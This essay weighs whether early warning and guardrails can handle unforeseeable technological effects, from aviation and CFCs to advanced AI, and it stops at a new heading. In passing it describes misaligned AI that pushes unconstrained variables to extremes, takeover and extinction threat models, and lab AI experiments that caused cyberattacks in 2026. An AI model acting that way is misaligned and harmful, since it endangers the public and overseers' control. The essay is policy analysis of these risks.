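# Whether early warning and guardrails suffice for technologies whose higher-order effects cannot be foreseen

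## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

It has been obvious since the first powered flights in 1903 that an aeroplane can crash and kill the people in it. Other effects appeared later. By the 1940s air forces were using aeroplanes to burn whole cities. Passengers carry infections between continents before they fall ill. Contrails, the ice clouds that form behind jets, trap heat and warm the climate. An engineer could have studied wings and engines for years without learning much about these later effects, because they depend on what governments, travellers and airlines did once flight had become cheap and reliable.

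Scholars of technology have argued for decades about whether a society can wait until a technology's unforeseeable higher-order effects begin to show before dealing with them, and the rise of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. Some think early warning and guardrails are enough, while others think they will come too late for certain technologies. Both sides use terms that need defining.

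A *higher-order effect* of a technology is a consequence that arises from how people, institutions and other technologies respond to it, not from its direct use. The distinction is not always sharp. A contrail is a direct effect of flying a jet, but contrails matter for the climate because airlines and passengers responded to cheap flight with roughly a hundred thousand flights a day.

The standard small example is fuel economy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), a law-review article on how societies have managed such dangers, reports that drivers whose cars use less fuel per mile drive more, which undoes up to a third of the saving. Parson expects social responses to matter most when an innovation opens a general capability, as smartphones and genetic manipulation do, and when the new choices include a familiar trap, such as an arms race or a pleasure now that brings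 harm later. *A New Categorical Imperative* (Metlay, 2021) compares an ordinary car with a self-driving one. Both do the same job, but the self-driving car also raises questions about employment, privacy, security and liability. Metlay argues that analysts tend to miss such effects because they concentrate on what the technology is for.

An *early warning* is a sign of danger that people can observe before the full harm occurs. It can be as undramatic as an animal test result. A *warning shot* is an early warning that is itself a harmful or alarming event, but one small enough to survive.

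A *guardrail* is a rule, design feature or institution that limits harm from a technology in use. An airliner's backup systems and the procedures its pilots rehearse are both guardrails. People in AI policy use the word more loosely. In 2024 California's governor asked for advice, including suitable guardrails, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) answered partly with protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events. Those measures mainly help people notice harm, so they are closer to sources of early warning. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign appears, so it combines early warning with a guardrail.

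*Precaution* is action against a possible harm before there is firm evidence that it will occur. The usual reason for it, according to *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, is that further delay will leave society and nature worse off in the end. How firm the evidence must be depends on the standard of proof. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies of hazards such as asbestos, lists standards from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. Choosing among them is a political decision because it determines who bears the losses when the decision turns out wrong.

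### Three kinds of ignorance

The claim that nobody can foresee a technology's effects may mean at least three things, and early warning is much more likely to work under some of these meanings than under others.

Sometimes people know what the harm would be but not how likely it is. From 1969, scientists understood that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistance that would matter for human medicine, but they had no sound basis for estimating the probability. The European Environment Agency calls this "uncertainty" and keeps the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are also known, as they have been for asbestos and lung disease since about 1965. Under uncertainty, observers can still set up monitoring because they know what to look for.

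In other cases people know the kind of harm but not the mechanism that produces it. Los Angeles residents knew their air was bad before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog to car exhaust in the 1950s. Parson finds this pattern in nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century, and concludes that the discovery of a new mechanism is a better sign of trouble ahead than a new technology is. By the time the mechanism is discovered, the activity that causes the harm is already widespread, and honest scientific doubt about the new claim mixes with the arguments of people who stand to lose money if it is true.

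The hardest case is a harm that nobody has thought of. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were stable under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced. Before 1974 nobody had proposed that they could destroy the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same 2001 study, notes that scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica during research with another purpose. Parson classes both CFCs and smog as newly identified mechanisms, but the two are very different for early warning. People in Los Angeles could see the harm in the street before anyone could explain it, whereas ordinary people could not notice damage to the ozone layer.

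Even under the third kind of ignorance, people can know how hard a harm would be to undo without knowing what the harm is. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs persist and spread, so they could have worked out that any problem with them would take many years to go away.

When a technology's effects surprise the people making decisions about it, somebody else often already knew about them. The European Environment Agency calls this "institutional ignorance" and finds it in most of its case studies. Better communication can fix it, but cannot fix the other three kinds.

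### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem of timing its best-known form, the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The philosopher Marvin Croy sets out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. Early in a technology's life they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 anyone in the business could have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or what mass driving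 would do to air and social life. Seventy years later, the effects were obvious and the car was very hard to change.

Collingridge argued that control gets harder because technologies come to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. Parson adds that people and firms come to have an interest in a technology and defend it. The result is generally called *lock-in*, a state in which an early choice of a technology or a rule becomes too hard to change.

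Societies do control some technologies, so the dilemma is not a law. Parson describes two ways in which they have got around it. First, a new machine often does harm through a mechanism that is already understood, such as the chemistry of its exhaust, and regulators can use that knowledge from the start. Second, societies can have strong control over a technology even when they know little about its risks. Civil aviation and nuclear power are too complicated for anyone to fully calculate how they might fail, but competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict safety rules. Parson attaches a condition to much of this record. Where rules lag behind a growing hazard and then catch up, the outcome counts as a success only if nature undergoes no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

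Collingridge's argument is strongest for higher-order effects, because their harm depends on how people respond to a technology. Nobody can know the harm until people respond, and controlling it means changing the behaviour of millions of users instead of the design of one machine.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite the dilemma often overlook much of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open. Croy raises a more serious problem, which is that ease of correction costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. If prediction is impossible, nobody can tell whether the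 expense is worthwhile.

Croy responds that predictions can be more or less accurate. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990, for example, were bound to be better than forecasts about the car in 1908. Croy also grants that a rule requiring some of the options under development to be correctable needs less foresight than a rule requiring every technology to be. That seems right, and it means that part of Collingridge's remedy is still usable.

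### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes the problem of timing in AI as an *evidence dilemma* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

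The evidence lags for several reasons. Tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Developers also keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems to themselves. Finally, major laws take years to draft, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

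Acting early can also go wrong, because the technology may change after a rule is written. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that models can also improve when they use more computing power while answering, so the threshold may now be a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

The two dilemmas overlap but differ. Collingridge worried that early regulators would know too little to justify acting. Bengio and colleagues add that early regulation may itself be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues treat lock-in as a reason to start sooner. They argue that because early choices about the internet's design and governance had lasting effects, policymakers should assess risks while the choices are still open. These two views of lock-in are compatible, because leaving a technology alone in its first years is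 also a choice that may become hard to reverse.

A *missed warning* is a real danger that someone warned of but nobody acted on in time. A *false alarm* is a danger that people acted on but that turned out not to exist. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two collections, published in 2001 and 2013, are missed warnings. This is weak evidence about how often each mistake happens, because the first collection left out false alarms, an omission the agency came to see as a gap. In its 2001 preface, the agency observed that the costs of preventing a harm are usually tangible, soon felt and borne by identifiable people, whereas the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and later. Officials who weigh only the costs they can see will therefore lean towards waiting, whether or not waiting is wise.

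### What it would take for early warning to suffice

To "suffice" cannot mean that nobody gets hurt. People died in the crashes from which aviation learned its rules, and most observers would still call that learning a success. The fear is of *irreversible harm*, harm that nobody can undo once they notice it, either because it is physically permanent or because society has come to depend on its cause. For early warning and guardrails to be enough against a given danger, four conditions have to hold:

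1. A sign of the danger appears before the harm is irreversible.
2. Somebody recognises the sign for what it is.
3. Somebody with the power to act on it does so.
4. A remedy that works can be in place in the time that is left.

This list, which no single author proposed, is a working test for comparing aviation, space, AI and other cases and showing where a response broke down. History gives good reason to separate the conditions. Britain's response to BSE, a new cattle disease that appeared there in 1986, failed the second condition. The government kept citing the absence of evidence on crucial points that nobody was investigating. Research into whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its other cases, adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action,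 but it either failed to reach the right people in time or they discounted it. The gap between identifying a problem and dealing with it was commonly years or decades, and occasionally more than a century.

The fourth condition can fail even when everyone is alert and willing to act. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model after its weights are released, so a warning sign that appears a month after release leaves fewer remedies than the same sign a month before.

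All four conditions have to hold together. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it hold, all four hold about 41% of the time. Recognition, decision and repair must also fit between the first sign and the point of no return, so ten years' notice is too short if they take fifteen years in total.

People who would wait for a danger to become clear before writing rules think that good guardrails come from *learning from use*, which means finding out about a technology's harms by deploying it. They think rules written sooner will mostly address the wrong problems. They conclude that a society should deploy the technology, watch it closely and respond to what it sees.

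People who would act sooner hold that some dangers of transformative technology arrive too fast for early warning and guardrails, cannot be undone, or leave nobody to learn from them. They want precaution against those dangers, together with *learning before use*, which means finding out about harms through research, testing or the passage of time, without deploying the technology.

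## The case for waiting until a danger takes shape

Nobody has set out the whole argument for waiting in one place. Its parts come from people who disagree about many things, including how soon AI will transform the world. Some doubt that any serious danger is near, while others think it may be and would still wait. It makes sense to consider each part separately, because an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

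### Control needs something concrete to control

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should put off most work on controlling advanced AI. His *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) starts from the premise that AI will probably spread as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and customers who mostly deal with problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors could do more damage before it was replaced, but owners already face that danger from human managers. Hanson thinks the usual remedies are good enough, with liability insurance to cover harm to bystanders.

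That leaves two reasons to wait. The first is that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and nobody has such knowledge of a machine that does not exist yet. The second is that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, grows and can pay for more analysis later. At a real return of 5% a year, for example, it would be 1.6 times as large after ten years and about 130 times after a century.

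Hanson likes to make this point with historical examples. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to start a research field on nuclear war or social media addiction. In a later version, someone in 1500 tries to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made a similar point in 2015 when he compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there. Russell's comparison fits better in one respect, because companies were already spending heavily on developing AI.

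These comparisons all depend on how far away the danger is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. On that estimate, the comparison with the year 1000 and the advice to invest are both reasonable. But money invested for only a few years grows little, and it cannot replace the time that some research needs. Hanson's own test, in the same interview, was whether building a research field would take roughly as long as the time left before people need it. By June 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, OpenAI's public timeline called for a fully autonomous AI researcher in March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence, but anyone who gives it much credence should conclude, by Hanson's test, that the field-building had to start some time ago.

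*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), an essay by a critic who expects disaster, accepts that control is complicated and that people in 1500 could not have planned for it. But the critic says AI differs from anything people faced in 1500 in three ways: the thing to control may be far more intelligent than any team of people, failing to control it probably means extinction, and all this may happen within a decade or two. Hanson disputes these claims, so the comparison with 1500 cannot settle the disagreement and persuades only people who already think the danger is distant or mild.

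Hanson says an early start would be justified if progress were *lumpy*, coming in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If a single breakthrough could deliver it, with the same chance every year, the chance would be 1 in 200 for next year and about 5% for the next decade. Hanson grants that odds like these would be a reason to act now. Suppose instead that it takes a hundred advances, one after another, each needing two years on average. The average is still two centuries, but steps that finish early largely offset steps that finish late, so about two times in three the total will fall within 10% of that figure. The chance of finishing in the next decade is practically zero.

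Hanson supports his case for small steps with two observations. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the best locomotives since about 1800 improved without any jump that made up much of the total. This is decent evidence about innovation in general, but it is less helpful about consequences, because a smooth increase in a cause can produce a sudden effect. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* compares the present to a pile of uranium approaching the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Each added brick is the same size, but only one starts the reaction. Steady progress may also be fast. If AI improves smoothly for five years and regulators need fifteen, the absence of jumps does not help them.

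One commenter on that essay fairly objects to the critic's argument, saying that an AI's superhuman intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice it growing, because it did not have that intelligence yet. Another commenter answers that developers had no good measure of which qualities were dangerous, and nothing in their training systems to stop a run when a model crossed a threshold. Whether owners would notice therefore depends partly on what they have built in advance. Hanson's taxi firm, for example, notices only because it already counts its passengers.

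### Safety comes from refining working machines

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares AI safety to aircraft safety in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview given while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He says nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it first. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. LeCun thinks people who call AI unsafe are like those who imagine the explosions. He argues that nobody can yet make a superintelligent system safe because nobody has a good design for one.

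A case from hospitals supports the idea that people learn things from using a technology that they miss while developing it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic, the software company that sold it, checked it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it had been predicting the illness partly from the treatment.

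TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The note is true, though LeCun could reply that flying was still worth it. His comparison depends more on who is left to respond after a failure. When an airliner crashes, investigators can study the wreck, regulators can ground that model of aircraft, and other manufacturers can change their designs. His argument holds only if people can still respond in these ways after an AI failure.

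Early warning and guardrails may not suffice, because a single omission from a system's objective can be enough to cause harm. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, responded to LeCun's earlier remark that an AI able to take over the world would be like a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. LeCun meant that it would take many stupid mistakes at once. Muehlhauser agreed that the danger was probably decades off, but answered with a passage from Russell. If a system can affect *n* things and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. For example, a controller told to maximise a factory's output, with no term for the river beside it, may use all the water. Russell adds that a highly capable system with access to the internet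 could have an irreversible effect on humanity.

LeCun proposes hard-wiring objectives into such systems so that they cannot produce an output that breaks the guardrails. He considers choosing those guardrails somewhat like writing laws for people, and not as hard as others claim. Russell's example suggests it is hard, since the designer has to remember the river. The proposal is also for controlling machines that nobody has built, which seems inconsistent with the view that safety must come from refining working ones.

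The turbojet comparison also assumes that testing is safe for outsiders. A test flight can kill its crew, but it does not endanger people in other countries. In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) stresses that the companies had not released the models involved. These failures were survivable, so the companies could learn from them, as LeCun would wish. But the failures weaken the assurance that tests will reveal dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anyone outside the company.

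### Trial and error finds dangers that foresight misses

The most general defence of learning from failure is older than the dispute over AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and to recover. Wildavsky attacked the demand for what he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they know it is harmless. This demand would forbid nearly everything, since people often find out whether something is harmless by trying it.

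People who try fewer new things also lose chances to replace the dangerous things they already have. Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it elsewhere, to people who may have no practice in handling it. A precaution can therefore make a society less safe even when the danger it targets is real.

Trial and error sometimes works well. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. Observers think automated high-frequency trading played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. The harm was obvious within minutes and mostly reversible, and regulators had a remedy.

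Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense where people can predict a danger with some confidence and know what to do about it. For example, a town that floods most springs should build a levee. Where either kind of knowledge is missing, he preferred to keep resources free for whatever turns up. He also expected trials to be small and spread among many people, so that each mistake would be small too.

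That last expectation fails in some of the most important cases. Each person who used a spray can containing CFCs was running a small trial, but they all damaged the same ozone layer, and the damage accumulated for decades before anyone noticed. A danger can also be both hard to predict and impossible to survive. Wildavsky's rule recommends resilience against such a danger because it is hard to predict, but resilience is useless if nobody is left to recover. The rule needs a third consideration, how bad and how permanent the worst error could be.

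People can also suffer an error without learning from it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who broadly agree with Wildavsky, point out that it is fairly easy to attribute a transport accident to a product's failure, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media does and regulators have been slow to act. Higher-order effects will tend to resemble the social media case. So much else changes at the same time that a society may live with a technology for fifteen years and still disagree about its effects.

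Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly conclude that resilience requires work beforehand. They recommend early warning systems, reporting of adverse events and more technical expertise in government, and they expect all of these to help no matter what AI turns out to be. They would wait only in a limited sense, holding off on strict rules while preparing to notice dangers and respond to them.

### Early rules can lock in mistakes

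Dean Ball advocates waiting, which is unusual for someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful soon. In an interview recorded in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90%. Ball had recently been the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan and was working at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, at the time of the interview. Ball worried that "regulation invites path dependency". A rule that addresses the wrong problem can steer a technology into a worse position and then be hard to remove.

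One of Ball's examples is open models, which anyone can download and run. They might prevent a few AI companies from acquiring enormous power. If so, a safety rule that made open release impractical would help create the concentration of power that Ball fears. Ball also admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible. This uncertainty supports the argument, because someone who can't tell which of these is true should not want a law that assumes either.

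Another example is *continual learning*, the ability to go on acquiring skills after training. Developers might achieve it with a vast working memory, in which case little about governing AI would have to change. Or they might find a way for a model to learn from everything by altering its own weights as it works, which would pose quite different risks. A test before release, for instance, would be a poor guide to what the model could do a month later. In 2025 Ball did not know which would happen, and did not want lawmakers to commit to one.

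Rules can also fix categories too early. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that classes insurance as a "high-risk" use of AI. An insurer might use AI to decide whether to pay a claim, or merely to read the text on a scanned form. Risk may vary more within the industry than between industries, and some of the tasks that will matter in ten years do not exist yet.

Ball accepts exceptions. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers could break current encryption, and mathematicians understand this well enough to design replacements in advance. Ball therefore supports new encryption standards before the machines arrive, as well as early investment in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, adds transparency requirements and whistleblower protection in a later summary, because these help in almost any future. The exceptions for encryption and biosecurity resemble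 Wildavsky's, since people know roughly what the danger is and what to do about it. Transparency, by contrast, is worth having early because it helps people find dangers they have not identified.

In the interview, Wiblin argued that if lawmakers wait until a danger is clear, they may not have time to build what they need to deal with it. He added that rules passed early could be tried out and revised, and that in a field changing this quickly, things may never become clear. Ball replied that policies affecting many people require more confidence than private bets, and that being 60 or 70% sure of a picture of the future is not enough. This is a persuasive reason for humility, but leaving AI alone also affects many people, and Ball does not explain why that choice should require less confidence.

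Events in 2026 gave both of them some support. The Trump administration issued an executive order in June setting up a testing programme for the most advanced models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The administration had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Ball also complained, according to The Cognitive Revolution, that officials had imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

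Ball can fairly say that this is how governments regulate things they do not understand, but we would also expect it if Wiblin's objection is right. A government that has no rules ready when it becomes alarmed will improvise some, and hurried rules can persist just as early ones do. The lock-in argument usually rests on comparing an early rule with a better-informed later one, but frightened officials may write the later rule in a few days.

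Ball's emphasis has shifted. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems leads to superintelligence within months or a couple of years, as a real possibility. Ball still opposed binding technical standards, expecting that officials would probably make safety worse, but wanted independent experts to check whether AI companies keep their promises. By June, according to SmarterX, Ball was proposing auditors certified by the government. Ball also announced a move to OpenAI that month, and told The Cognitive Revolution that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by deployment do not yet apply. That makes it harder to wait for problems to appear in use. In October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent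 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball urged an audience not to accept as inevitable that machines will replace people as the driving force of society.

### Distant effects are too hard to predict

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that foresight is limited. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like and how to prepare for it, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They therefore plan for a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is now, and decline to look beyond that. Ball similarly observes that when the iPhone came out in 2007, anyone could predict that people would carry a web browser in their pocket, but hardly anyone could have predicted Uber or what social media would do to politics.

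This claim seems right about higher-order effects, but it supports less delay than it may appear to, because the comparison with the Industrial Revolution includes the advice to prepare for the next stage. Planners also don't always need to know the details. Somebody who could not predict computers might still have predicted that factories would draw people into crowded towns, which would need clean water.

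The argument that poor foresight is a reason to wait depends on change being slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical evidence for this. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. They accept that this pattern could break. If people adopted AI for important tasks very quickly, regulators might intervene too late, so they want someone to keep measuring the rate of adoption.

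That measure would have missed the attacks of summer 2026, which came from models that no customer had adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and conclude that the pace of development matters little. Slow adoption gives society time to respond to AI's effects on jobs, schools and politics, which their essay covers best, but it gives no time to respond to a system that does its damage from inside a laboratory.

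It is harder to decide what to do about dangers that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations then resolved the question. The astronomers could wait because the possible impact was seven years away and observing the asteroid did not make it more likely. With AI, much of the research that would resolve the question involves building more capable systems, which could increase the danger.

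### Where the argument needs gradual change and recoverable failures

Hanson's advice to wait for concrete systems depends on change being gradual, as Hanson acknowledges. It also depends on early failures being like the taxi firm's, which a customer can notice and correct. LeCun's and Wildavsky's arguments depend more on failures being recoverable, because both treat mistakes as the source of knowledge. But change must be somewhat gradual for their arguments too, since a lesson from one failure is useful only if people can apply it before the next, larger one.

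The lock-in argument is stronger. A badly chosen rule is a problem whether technology moves slowly or quickly, and foresight is no better in a crisis. Rapid change makes both problems worse. But neither problem justifies waiting unless waiting carries fairly little risk. If a technology may do permanent harm within a few years, policymakers must weigh their uncertainty about the right rule against their uncertainty about whether they will have a later chance to write one. Ball, like Narayanan and Kapoor, treats uncertainty as a reason to wait by assuming that chance will come, either because AI spreads slowly or because its early harms leave institutions able to respond.

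## The case for acting before a danger is visible

People who would wait assume that they will have a later chance to act. Early warning can provide that chance only if a sign appears in time, somebody recognises it, somebody with power acts on it, and a remedy can be ready before the harm becomes permanent. Most arguments for precaution are based on the claim that at least one of these conditions will not be met.

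### Some failures allow no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), classified dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car affects one person, who can recover. A genocide destroys a whole people, but the rest of humanity survives. An *existential risk* threatens everyone and allows no recovery, because it would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot deal with such a danger, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. Instincts may not help much either, because people developed their habits of caution in response to dangers that humanity survived, such as epidemics, car accidents and world wars.

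In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) draws the same conclusion and describes one such error that nearly happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine's crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the group's other three submarines, those two could have fired it, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

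A nuclear war might have left nobody to learn from it, but people can learn a lot from a near miss if they hear about it. Bostrom and Ord have therefore shown only that the harm itself cannot serve as the warning. The first condition can still hold if a smaller event provides one. The torpedo incident did, but the public heard about it only decades later. Near misses are also easy to misread, since an optimist could take Arkhipov's refusal as proof that the safeguards worked.

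People can sometimes study a danger before running the risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they did the calculations and concluded that it would not. The alarm was false, but checking it took little effort. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

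Ord thinks learning from failure is unreliable even when everyone survives. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he says it works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, perhaps for a couple of election cycles, and that politicians then stop paying for defences. So for dangers that strike once a century, the third condition may fail even though the last disaster gave ample warning of the next.

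### The worse the outcome, the smaller the chance worth heeding

Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms already follow this reasoning when they take in many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

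Acting before a danger is visible makes sense because even an unlikely harm can have a large *expected loss*, which is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose one technology has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected losses are 5,000 and 800,000 lives, so the second technology deserves far more attention, even though it will almost certainly kill nobody.

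The same arithmetic can count against precaution. Suppose a six-month delay would halve the second danger, saving 400,000 expected lives, but the technology would save a million lives a year. The delay would then lose 500,000 lives, more than it saves, so it would not be worthwhile, at least for someone who counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom does, may reach the opposite conclusion. Price's principle is therefore a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but it is not enough to determine how much to give up to prevent one.

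The principle bears mainly on the second condition. People often fail to recognise a sign because they are waiting for strong evidence, and Price argues that they should not wait when the possible harm is extreme. Anyone who dismisses such a danger therefore carries the heavier burden of proof. Price was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

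Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. It is unclear what should count as a flight in the case of AI. If each new frontier model counts as one, and companies release a hundred a year, the limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every year.

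Confident estimates of small risks also deserve suspicion. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets, as engineers had warned the night before. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. A low estimate is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

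### Change may outrun the response

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to shorten the time available for a remedy, the fourth condition. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that done by people. Once AI systems do about as much thinking as people, the combined total will grow much faster than before. They think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

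One thought experiment squeezes the century after 1925 into a decade. At that pace, the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Faster technological change is dangerous because some things, such as people's thinking and institutions' procedures, do not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century's inventions while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 a committee of the US drug regulator met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results,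 possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

They argue that a government that waits until it is certain of an intelligence explosion will be too late to prepare, just as a householder cannot buy home insurance after seeing smoke. The comparison fits in one way, because some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will need them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having it all, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The comparison is poor in other ways. Insurers can set a sensible premium because they know how often houses burn, whereas nobody knows how much preparation for an intelligence explosion is justified. Insurance also pays out only after a loss, which would not help if nobody survived.

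MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, possibly within a decade. Their whole argument for acting early depends on this forecast, which Hanson would dispute. They answer doubters by saying that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, but this is persuasive only for measures that need few resources. They also accept that AI will help with the response, and would leave some problems for it to solve. For example, searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better. But AI may not greatly shorten the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, replace a head of government or give officials the background they need, so people would have to start on those earlier.

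### There may be no alarm that everyone accepts

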